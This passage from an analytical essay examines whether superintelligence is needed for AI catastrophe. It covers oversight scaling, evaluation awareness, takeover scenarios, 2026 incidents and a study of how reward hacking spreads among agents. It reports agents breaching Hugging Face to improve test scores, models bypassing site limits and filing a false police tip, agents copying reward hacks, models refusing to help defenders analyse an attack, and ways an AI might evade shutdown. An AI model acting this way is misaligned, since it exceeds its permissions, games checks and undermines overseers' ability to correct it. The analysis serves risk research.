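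Whether the chess comparison holds therefore depends on whether a system that starts with few pieces can get more. It might if it is good at breaking into computers or persuading people, and a developer can test for those abilities directly.

### Efficient agents

Yudkowsky defines being outmatched more exactly, using the idea of an *efficient* agent, which never makes a real error that you could have predicted. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* divides this into a condition on estimates and a condition on plans. Both are relative to a particular observer and domain.

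For estimates, the condition is that the observer can't tell which way the agent will be wrong:

E[true value − agent's estimate | everything the observer knows] = 0

The agent may still be badly wrong. A superintelligence wouldn't know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, for example. But if we had good grounds to expect its estimate to be 10% too high, it could use the same grounds to correct the estimate.

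The stock price of a large company, for example, can turn out to be very wrong, and may fall sharply when traders find out. But according to Arbital, anyone who claims to have a reliable method of predicting 10% moves in such prices over a month is mistaken. If the method used public information, other traders would already have acted on it and moved the price.

For plans, the condition is that the observer can't think of a better one:

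expected value of the agent's plan ≥ expected value of any plan the observer can think of

A plan's value depends on the agent's own preferences, and only plans available to the agent count. A modern chess program meets this condition relative to an ordinary player. If the program seems to blunder, the player should conclude that the move is good for some reason they can't see. Arbital does not extend this claim to the best human players, who might still find a real mistake if they had hours to think.

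An AI that is efficient relative to a person has taken into account whatever that person has noticed. This undermines the common argument that a dangerous AI would be caught because it would overlook something, such as a log file or a second lock. Safeguards that depend on such an AI being careless are therefore unreliable.

A superintelligence need not be efficient, though. Suppose an AI forecasts how many loaves a bakery will sell. Its forecasts are typically off by 5 loaves, and the baker's by 20. But the AI's forecast is always 5 too low for the day before a public holiday, and the baker has noticed. Although the AI is more accurate overall, it isn't efficient relative to her, because she can improve its forecasts by adding 5 on those days.

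One commenter on Arbital's page offers a proof that superintelligences are efficient at everything. The commenter assumes that an AI corrects any bias it knows about, and that a superintelligence is better than people at predicting its own errors. The AI would then have already foreseen and removed any error that people could foresee. But if "better" means better on average, the AI may still miss an error that a person spots. If it means at least as good in every case, the commenter has assumed the conclusion.

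Another commenter objects that the safety problem doesn't change in kind when a system becomes smarter than people in every way, because superintelligence is enough for many interesting things but almost none of them require it. Large companies, for example, can do a great deal of harm even though they aren't efficient. Arbital argues that they aren't because a company's share price often jumps when it finally dismisses a boss whom the whole market knew to be a mistake. The person replying on the page concedes that people often assume efficiency when their conclusion needs much less, but defends the concept as an answer to anyone who expects a very capable AI to choose a plan that a person could easily improve.

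### A proof that covers every program

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, a 2021 paper by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, seems to show mathematically that people could never check whether a superintelligence is safe. It builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop when run on that input.

No program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or loop forever. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the result. The program would loop forever if the result was "stops" and stop if the result was "loops forever", so the checker would be wrong either way.

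Alfonseca and colleagues then suppose that somebody has a perfect harm-checker, which can tell whether any given program will ever harm people. Take any program T with input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, somewhere it can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful once T has finished. In short:

the new program does harm ⇔ T stops on input I

To find out whether T stops, someone could give the new program to the harm-checker. A perfect harm-checker would therefore also be a perfect stopping-checker, which Turing proved cannot exist.

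No step of this proof depends on intelligence. T could be a simple loop that adds up invoices. The only property of superintelligence that the paper uses is the ability to run any program, which an ordinary laptop also has. The same proof rules out a perfect harm-checker for payroll software, which companies still run every month.

A useful safety checker doesn't have to be perfect. It can reject every program it can't prove safe, which blocks the dangerous ones along with many harmless ones. Engineers can write critical software in restricted forms that make proofs easier. An owner who switches a program off after an hour only needs to know what it can do in that hour. None of this is easy with today's AI, because nobody knows how to define "harms people" mathematically or prove much about a large neural network. But these difficulties don't come from Turing's result on the halting problem,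 and they apply to weak systems too.

The paper adds that no program can decide in general whether another program is superintelligent. The assessor the company wanted to hire therefore could not rely on a program to answer that question in every case, but the same limit applies to almost any question about what programs do.

### Checking a stronger system's work

In practice, the second claim means that people will stop noticing when a system's work is wrong. HotNews.ro's *Angajați ai celor mai mari companii de AI se tem că modelele* cites an AI researcher, quoted by Axios, who expects models that are really smarter than people to be able to fool them and thinks many of today's safeguards would then be useless.

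Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Anyone can check a completed sudoku, and a simple program can check a formal proof that took 10,000 agents to find, though somebody still has to make sure that it proves the right theorem. Other work is harder to check. Any flaws in a plan for a new hospital may not show for ten years, and an AI's review of its own safety may be hard to check without redoing the review.

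What a person can safely hand over to an AI agent depends on who checks its work. An accountant reviewing a bakery's books could find a false entry by a bookkeeping agent that the baker would miss. The agent has the same capability profile and permissions in both cases, so a profile of the AI leaves out how well the overseer can check its work. But this information concerns one task and one overseer, and people can use it without deciding whether the agent is superintelligent.

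Researchers at OpenAI began to measure the problem in 2023. They couldn't study people supervising a superhuman AI, so Collin Burns and colleagues studied a weak model supervising a strong one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they first trained a small model on correct answers. The small model then answered new questions, with plenty of mistakes, and the researchers trained a large model on those flawed answers. Finally, they compared it with a copy of the same large model that had learnt from correct answers:

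share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (student trained on correct answers − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the properly trained copy 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points, or 60% of the gap. A student that only copied its teacher would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

The students did better than their teachers. A GPT-4 student with a teacher at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019, recovered nearly 80% of the gap on standard language tasks when the training method let it keep its own answer if it was confident. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to how companies train chatbots to behave.

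The large model probably did well because it already had the skill and the small one only had to show it what the task was. This is encouraging, because a weak supervisor may not need to understand everything the stronger model does. But Burns and colleagues listed reasons why the real case could be harder. A superhuman model might be very good at imitating human errors, and their large model had already been trained on a great deal of human text about tasks like these. The large models also had no reason to hide what they could do.

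Anthropic returned to the same problem in 2026, with small open models. Two researchers recovered about a quarter of the gap in a week. A team of Claude agents then developed methods that recovered nearly all of it. The best method worked less well on coding and had no clear benefit on one of Anthropic's production models. Some of the agents also found ways to raise their score without solving the problem, and people had to catch this. So AI may well speed up research on how to supervise AI, but someone still needs to check the results.

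People can also use AI to extend their own checking. In a 2024 experiment, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about a story they hadn't read. Two AI models that had read it argued for opposing answers and could support their cases with quotations that a program had verified. The human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without this help. The verified quotations matter because they gave the judges evidence that neither debater could make up.

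How well a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system depends on the task. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues had AI models play four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to get past it. They estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 rating points above it in general ability, a lead that would give a chess player an expected score of 91%. The overseer could use a chain of intermediate models, each supervising the next one up.

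| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding the liar | 13.5% |
| Finding a flaw hidden in computer code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The gap in general ability is the same in every row, but oversight is about five times as likely to succeed in debate as in the wargames. General ability still matters, since success fell further against stronger systems. Adding steps to the chain doesn't solve this, because each step can fail. If each of ten steps works 95% of the time, all ten work only about 60% of the time.

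Such chains may soon be necessary. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, wrote to the prime minister on November 30, 2026 about AI doing AI research. According to Inc. Russia, AISI warned that if AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and errors those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. AISI admits that this is a conjecture. The warning is about quantity, since a million lines of ordinary code can be too much for people to review even if they could understand each line.

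*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 interviews with experts and concluded that people's ability to audit, monitor and investigate AI was likely to erode unless somebody acted. By December AISI had measurements, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than expected. The models involved are far from superintelligent by most definitions, so oversight is getting harder well before AI reaches that level.

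### Tests that a weaker system passed

A company tests a system while people can still switch it off. Yudkowsky and Soares think the results are weak evidence of what the system will do once people can't switch it off. They compare the problem to building a space probe, which engineers can test only on the ground and can't repair after launch. Unlike a probe, an AI could make the problem worse by recognizing when it is being tested.

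A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous, and that a safe system always passes the company's tests. A dangerous system has a 90% chance of failing each test it doesn't recognise, independently of the other tests.

| What a dangerous system does | Chance it is dangerous after passing 1 test | After passing 100 tests |
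|---|---|---|
| Never recognises a test | 1.1% | About 0% |
| Recognises 96% of tests and behaves well in those | 9.7% | 0.3% |
| Behaves well until it could win a conflict | 10% | 10% |

In the middle row, a single test is nearly useless, but a company that runs enough of them will eventually catch the system off guard. In the bottom row, no number of tests helps, because no test gives the system a real chance to win. This holds even if the system can't recognise tests, as long as it judges its own chances correctly.

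The 96% figure comes from a real result, but that result supports a weaker claim. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to AISI findings reported in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model can consider this possibility without being sure of it or acting differently because of it, just as a careful job candidate might wonder whether a friendly chat in the lift is part of the interview and still be just as friendly.

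Anthropic has studied whether its models' suspicion that they are being tested affects what they do. Its investigators read signs of the model's internal state and score how strongly test awareness connects to a concrete choice. The connection was strong in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

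Models that reason about tests don't necessarily behave better in them than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is meant to measure. They respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they were trying to look good when tested. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests still helped to compare them. This is good evidence against dismissing tests altogether, but it doesn't apply to the bottom row of the table, because none of these models could have won a conflict in either setting.

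A model can also wrongly believe that it is being tested. After one such case involving real people, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recommended that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons as if the situation were simulated. Testers can therefore learn from bad results even when good results may be uninformative.

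The main objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is that AI improves in steps, and people can learn from each one. The system in the bottom row needs excellent judgement. Developers would probably first build systems with the same drives but worse judgement, which would act on those drives too early and get caught. Developers could then study those failures and change their methods.

That is plausible, but gradual progress doesn't guarantee enough time to learn from early failures. The AI Futures Project forecasts very fast growth without a sudden jump, and notes that continuous growth can still be dangerous. Learning from failures also requires finding their cause. If a developer only trains a model until the failures stop, the training may have removed the drive behind them or taught the model to wait for a better opportunity, and the test results would look the same. Cotra (2026),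 in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on the tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive hidden misalignment. It bases the second claim partly on experience with previous models. The limitations it lists include that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale and that test awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. If either is true, experience with previous models is weaker evidence for that claim.

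METR reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but METR says that nothing was redacted and that the conclusions didn't change.

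This is the best current evidence that exceeding people could change what is safe. The argument that a system is safe because it can't do much harm stops holding as the system improves. Somebody then has to replace it with an argument about what the system tends to do or how well people can contain it. METR doubts that Anthropic has such an argument yet. But the abilities that matter in METR's judgement are those a model would need to cause a catastrophe, and a model could acquire them without becoming better than people at nearly everything.

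### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Most technologies became safe because people made mistakes and fixed them. An invented example shows how a decision changes when people can no longer fix their mistakes. A company can use a system for 12 months and gain 10 each month. There is a 20% chance that the system has a hidden fault, which would appear in the first month and cost 50.

If the company can repair the fault, it loses 50 in the first month and gains 10 in each of the other 11, so it ends the year with 60. Without a fault it ends with 120. If it can't repair the fault or turn the system off, it loses 50 every month and ends with −600.

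Expected value with repair = 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 60 = 108

Expected value without repair = 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × (−600) = −24

The fault is just as likely in both cases and does the same damage in the first month. With repair, the system would be worth using even if the company knew it was faulty, but without repair it is worth using only if the chance of a fault is below one in six. A developer who plans to release a system and fix problems as they appear relies on the first calculation. Yudkowsky and Soares think the second will apply to superintelligence, with human extinction in place of the −600.

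Many irreversible mistakes don't require superintelligence. An agent of modest ability can delete a company's only copy of its records, and a laboratory can let a virus escape. Anthropic's report already considers irreversible threats separately from reversible ones, for models that Anthropic does not describe as superintelligent. Conversely, if a superintelligence could only answer questions about protein shapes, people could easily recover from a bad answer as long as someone tested the proteins before giving them to a patient.

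A system much stronger than its overseers may resist attempts to correct it. A badly designed bridge can't stop a city from replacing it. Backups and off switches make an AI's mistakes reversible only if the AI doesn't interfere with them, or can't. A system that is better than its overseers at hacking and persuasion could interfere if it were inclined to.

Exceeding human overseers requires a lead on only a few particular tasks. If a system could defeat people's attempts to shut it down, its mistakes might be permanent even if it wrote poetry badly and couldn't learn to run a hospital. "Takeover-capable AI" describes this danger more directly than "superintelligence" does.

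Yudkowsky and Soares can answer this from their first claim. If people can't foresee how a stronger opponent will win, they can't list every ability it would need. A developer who tested only for hacking and persuasion would miss a system that took control by some other route. A broad concept covers routes that nobody has thought of, because a system that exceeds people at virtually everything will probably also exceed them at the abilities those routes require. But people who can't list the routes also can't know that all of them require superintelligence, so a system well short of it might find one first.

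## Catastrophic harm from autonomous systems short of superintelligence

A system well short of superintelligence could contribute to a catastrophe in at least four ways. It could give one person a dangerous skill. Many copies of it could act together against people. It could take over so much ordinary work that people gradually lose their influence. It could also replace the soldiers and officials whom a small group needs to rule everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a fifth possibility, in which an AI seizes control while people do everything they can to stop it.

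The table gives a rough minimum for each scenario. These are judgements, since nobody can test most of them.

| Scenario | Abilities | Autonomy | Access | What superintelligence would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of one dangerous skill | Expert help with the steps an attacker can't manage alone | Almost none, because a person directs the work | An ordinary user's account, while the attacker supplies the equipment | Weapons that no expert would think of |
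| Many human-level copies acting together | Those of a skilled remote worker | High | Computing power for millions of copies, then money and property | Success with far fewer copies |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Good and cheap enough to replace people in most jobs | Moderate, with routine decisions made alone | Whatever companies and governments choose to hand over | A faster change that leaves fewer jobs for people |
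| Concentration of power | Good enough to replace soldiers, police and officials | Moderate, under orders from the top | Weapons, surveillance and government records | Success for a smaller group against stronger opponents |
| One system against full human resistance | Far beyond people at hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons research | Complete | Little at first, as long as the system can gain more | Probably the whole scenario |

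Superintelligence, or something close to it, looks necessary only in the last row. In the others it would make the harm larger or quicker.

### One dangerous skill

A person who wants to start an epidemic already has the goal, and can supply the laboratory and do the physical work. The AI only has to help with the steps that the person would otherwise get wrong, which it can do without any autonomy and even if it is very bad at everything else.

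Anthropic was already treating this as a practical problem in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, a model few people would have called superintelligent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* reports that the company gave the model stricter safeguards against helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a standard test of planning tasks related to bioweapons, people who used the model were 2.5 times as successful as they would have been without it.

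To see why such a modest improvement could matter, suppose 100 people a year try to make a weapon of this kind, each with a 0.1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. If AI makes each of them 2.5 times as likely to succeed, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9975¹⁰⁰, or about 22%. A better plan on paper may raise the real success rate by much less, because laboratory work often goes wrong in ways that plans don't cover. Still, the company's decision depended on one skill and on who might use it, and judging the model's general intelligence would not have improved that decision.

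### Several hundred million remote workers

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known case that human-level AI could be enough for a takeover in his 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He accepts that a system with Bostrom's superpowers could defeat humanity, but argues that the danger doesn't depend on them. He imagines a system, built around 2036, that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do, and no more.

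Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Once training ends, the developer can use the same computers to run copies:

number of copies for a year = computation used in training ÷ computation one copy uses in a year

Suppose training takes 10³⁰ operations and one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so one copy uses 3.15 × 10²¹ operations a year. With as much computation as training took, the developer could run about 320 million copies for a year. Karnofsky estimates several hundred million, which is over 1,000 times the staff of Google, over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers.

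Karnofsky sets aside why AIs would want to fight people and asks only whether they could win. He argues that if people tried to switch off the servers, the AIs could find somewhere safe to run, for example by recruiting people to rent property for them. Others hope that rival companies' AIs would keep one another in check. Karnofsky thinks this fails if the AIs share goals that people don't have and are willing to cooperate, because the total resources on each side would then decide the outcome.

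The scenario depends heavily on coordination. Three hundred million copies that follow separate instructions from separate customers are a workforce, and most of those customers would want them to stop a takeover. If the copies did act together, they might count as a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, but only because their owner ran more of them, without improving the model.

### Losing influence a job at a time

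In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario in which no AI has to fight anyone. They argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people's work. That need means they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. If AI does the work instead, the need disappears and people's ability to steer the institutions weakens.

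In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. A customer can buy coffee because she earns a wage, and thousands of growers, drivers and baristas bring it to her because they want wages too. Suppose AI could do nearly all these jobs for less. A company that kept people in charge of its decisions would become slower and more expensive than its rivals, so it would hand those decisions to AI. Young people would see no point in training for jobs that AI would soon take, which would make employers rely on AI even more. The companies that profited could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and a government that depended on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens think.

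Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 60 of it in wages, and AI then raises production to 1,000 while wages stay at 60. Workers can buy as much as before, but they are relatively disempowered because their share of the economy has fallen from 60% to 6% and they have lost most of their say in what it produces. If AI companies then bid up the price of land and energy fivefold, the same wages may no longer cover food and rent, which would be absolute disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

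The scenario requires only part of what "superintelligence" means. AI has to be broadly capable, because people who are still essential to important work can bargain or go on strike, but it doesn't have to outperform people greatly, or at all. A system slightly worse than an accountant that costs a hundredth as much will still take most of the accountant's clients, and price isn't part of Bostrom's definition. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly lists the competence involved in a gradual loss of control as "variable" and attributes the harm to many systems instead of one.

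The weakest step is from losing economic importance to losing political power. Norway's government gets a great deal of money from oil, which takes few workers to produce, and Norway is still a democracy. But it was a democracy long before it found oil, and its oil industry has never looked likely to replace its civil servants. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption matters here because if progress stopped, people could be left with fewer jobs but plenty of influence.

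### Power for whoever gives the orders

Kulveit and colleagues worry mostly about power passing to AI systems, but a few people might use AI to seize it instead. Even brutal rulers have needed other people to carry out their orders. The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 failed partly because elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament. A force of AI-controlled weapons could remove that obstacle, and it would only need to be about as capable as the soldiers it replaced. AI could also read citizens' messages, and run the ministries if civil servants walked out.

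An AI system that reliably followed its owner's orders, never deceived the owner and never exceeded its permissions could still help that owner seize a country. The danger would come from the system's obedience, which is usually a virtue. To judge the risk, we would have to know who can command the system, whether anyone else can overrule them, and what weapons and records the system controls. We can't learn any of this from the capability profile or the word "superintelligence".

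Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim about weapons in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*. On their three-level scale of autonomy, level 1 systems pursue goals that people have set, level 2 systems also adapt to changes around them, and level 3 systems can develop their own goals. They hold that lethal weapons at level 2, without responsible human oversight, are already enough for an existential threat. They assert this more than they argue for it, and much would depend on how many such weapons existed and who owned them. But a weapon can be dangerous while pursuing goals that a person has set.

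### Takeover-capable AI

"Full human resistance" is a very demanding condition for the remaining scenario. In practice, people might notice the problem late, disagree about what was happening, or decide that switching everything off would cost too much. An AI might therefore face only partial resistance.

*Takeover-capable AI* is AI able to seize control from humans in the world as it is, whatever its general level of intelligence. As a rough condition:

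what the system can do with the access it has or can gain > the resistance people would actually put up

Suppose two countries use the same AI model. One keeps its weapons and power stations off any network the model can reach, monitors its data centres closely, and has practised running essential services without AI. The other lets the model operate its drones, electricity grid and payrolls, and has dismissed the people who used to do these jobs. The model might be takeover-capable only in the second country, even though its test results are the same in both. It might also become takeover-capable in the first country as soon as the government connects it to the grid.

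More caution doesn't always clearly lower the risk. Karnofsky argues that a world with few AI systems could in some ways be more dangerous than one with many, because a single rogue system could copy itself with little competition for server space.

An assessor would find the term "takeover-capable" at least as hard to apply as "superintelligent". Nobody can test a system for this by letting it try to take over. The assessor would have to estimate the strength of the world's defences as well as the system's abilities, and the estimate could soon be out of date. A system that can't take over may be able to build one that can, so checking only today's system against today's defences could miss the danger. But a government can at least strengthen the defences, even after a model's release.

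### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

In the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, takes AGI to stand for "autonomous general intelligence". On this account, the greatest danger comes from systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent at the same time. AlphaFold is very good at its one task but is neither general nor autonomous. A driverless car is autonomous but can only drive. Aguirre wants developers to build systems that lack at least one of the three properties, because such tools are easier to control.

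Aguirre's account distinguishes between systems that Bostrom's definition of superintelligence groups together, because that definition leaves out autonomy. A brilliant system that answers engineers' questions might have the same capabilities as one that runs a building site on its own. Aguirre would treat the second as much more dangerous, and its owner could make it safer by removing its autonomy while keeping its knowledge.

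The account fits a takeover well, whether by one system or many copies, because the AI would have to plan and act for itself across many kinds of work. It fits the other scenarios less well. Misuse requires only one skill, since the attacker supplies the autonomy, and an obedient army requires neither great intelligence nor much breadth. Aguirre would still regulate systems with only one or two of the properties, but more lightly. A regulator who focused on the combination could therefore overlook a narrow biology tool that would help someone start an epidemic.

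It is also hard to say how autonomous a system is. Owners decide how much they want it to do alone, but in 2026 several systems did considerably more than their owners wanted.

### What agents did in 2026

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes what happened when OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills in July 2026. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to leave one another messages and get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for help with the test. An unreleased research model did most of this. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that between July 11 and 13 the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private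 code repositories. They also gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's own research computers. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

The agents broke into another company for a petty reason, to get better marks on a test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they believed the grading program would also check how they had found it. It didn't, so the break-in earned them no extra marks.

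The agents' coordination is relevant to Karnofsky's scenario because nobody had arranged it. They divided the work, and some stopped pursuing their own tasks to help the group. One agent noted that it shouldn't harm a real company's systems and paused, then carried on when another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. But agents also got in the way of each other's work, some refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

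The outcome depended on defences as much as on ability. The tests ran without several protections that OpenAI gives its customers. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could cut how often a model broke into infrastructure during such tests by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These are the company's own estimates, made with hindsight. Some staff had noticed the messages in late May, but the people who led the response to an earlier problem on July 5 didn't know how significant the messages were.

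Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) reports that leading American models refused to process the data Hugging Face needed to analyse the attack, because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, instead. In the same report, Matt Suiche, an engineer at a security company, says his company's agents had achieved similar results without using the latest models.

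In July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had also reached real systems during hacking tests, with the first incident in April. A September follow-up identified two recurring problems: Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to do harm to finish a task. In the case that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Both problems are propensities, which a hacking score does not measure.

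Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, covers milder cases, which the company says had minimal real-world impact. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several of them. One model ran commands on a university's server to finish a calculation. Another submitted a real government form when it should have used a practice copy, and Mythos 5 twice obtained public data without paying the fee. In most cases, Claude couldn't finish a task as instructed and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping.

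The oddest case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model far short of superintelligence. Anthropic had asked it to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip, written as if by someone who remembered seeing a person "matching the description", though the page didn't describe any suspect. Haiku's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but didn't mention forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample text and wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

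According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), the police did not see the tip until after Anthropic told them about it in October, when they found it marked as spam in the website's records. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* quotes the police calling the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Haiku needed only live internet access and the ability to read a page and fill in a form. The harm was small because there was only one tip and a spam filter caught it. Sending ten thousand tips that were more convincing to many police forces would require little more ability and could waste a great deal of detectives' time.

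### How cheating spreads

The messages between OpenAI's agents raised the question of whether one agent's bad behaviour leads others to copy it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round in experiments with several rounds. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in how it grades the work.

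Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that rejected every correct solution. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. An agent could honestly submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault. Cheating meant writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared file that listed their teammates' code and, in most cases, whether the system had accepted it.

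Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When single agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and didn't see the sentence. Once the file contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

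Catching a cheat didn't always stop later agents from cheating. Vaid had an AI reviewer read each submission, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agents saw the cheats in the file, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of 172 still cheated. A note that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
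| After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| After an AI reviewer had judged the cheat | 34% |
| On a new problem, after seeing an accepted cheat on the first | 70% |
| On a new problem, after starting the first with an empty file | 32% |

The experiments suggest that agents copied the cheat both because they took its acceptance as permission and because it showed them how to pass. Labels changed their behaviour even when the code stayed the same, but many agents copied cheats even when they were marked as rejected.

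Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were honest. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of neighbours, because a problem that invites cheating makes both an agent and its neighbours more likely to cheat.

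Warnings about cheating worked well if they came early. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 out of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 when one honest agent posted a warning and to 2 when two honest agents did. Once the system had accepted the cheat, though, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

These results show that a company can't fully judge a team of agents by testing each one alone, but not that AI systems would unite against people. The agents copied a shortcut that helped each of them with its own task, while a takeover would require them to pursue a shared goal, which would often hinder their own tasks. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems. About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, and the only Anthropic model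 in the study never cheated.

### From small incidents to extreme ones

A sceptic can accept everything in this record and still deny that it tells us much about catastrophe. A false tip in a spam folder is a very long way from human extinction, and even the Hugging Face breach did less damage than many attacks by human criminals. One way to see the force of this reply is to split the probability of a catastrophe caused by rogue agents into steps:

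P(catastrophe) = P(agents exceed their task) × P(nobody stops them in time, if they do) × P(they cause extreme harm, if nobody stops them)

The incidents of 2026 are good evidence about the first two factors, at least for agents under test, but they provide very little evidence about the last. Even if we knew that the first factor was 50% and the second 20%, the chance of catastrophe could still be anything from 0 to 10%, depending on what the agents could do next.

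The incidents recorded so far may also involve systems unlike those that would cause a catastrophe. The agents that reached Hugging Face were trying to pass a test and made little effort to hide their reasoning. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky compares an AI takeover to a revolution, in which people mostly avoid hopeless attacks on the government until they see a chance to act together and win. He expects some warning signs, including scattered incidents of AI systems causing trouble, but doubts that they would enable people to stop a takeover. A system waiting for such a chance would pass its tests and cause few incidents, so the small amount of harm so far, like passed tests, is weak evidence of safety. OpenAI itself warns that future incidents may not resemble the one at Hugging Face.

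We learn more from small incidents when a larger one would have the same causes. Airlines study near misses because the same faulty instrument or misheard instruction can cause a crash. A break-in at a hospital group could start as the one at Hugging Face did, with agents persisting at a task and nobody watching them closely enough, and it could kill patients without any AI trying to take over the world. Small incidents are less useful for judging the risk from an attacker who asks a chatbot about viruses, because that person would try not to cause any before the attack itself. A gradual loss of human influence might never produce an incident, since each step would look like a company saving money.

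## How AI companies set and use capability thresholds

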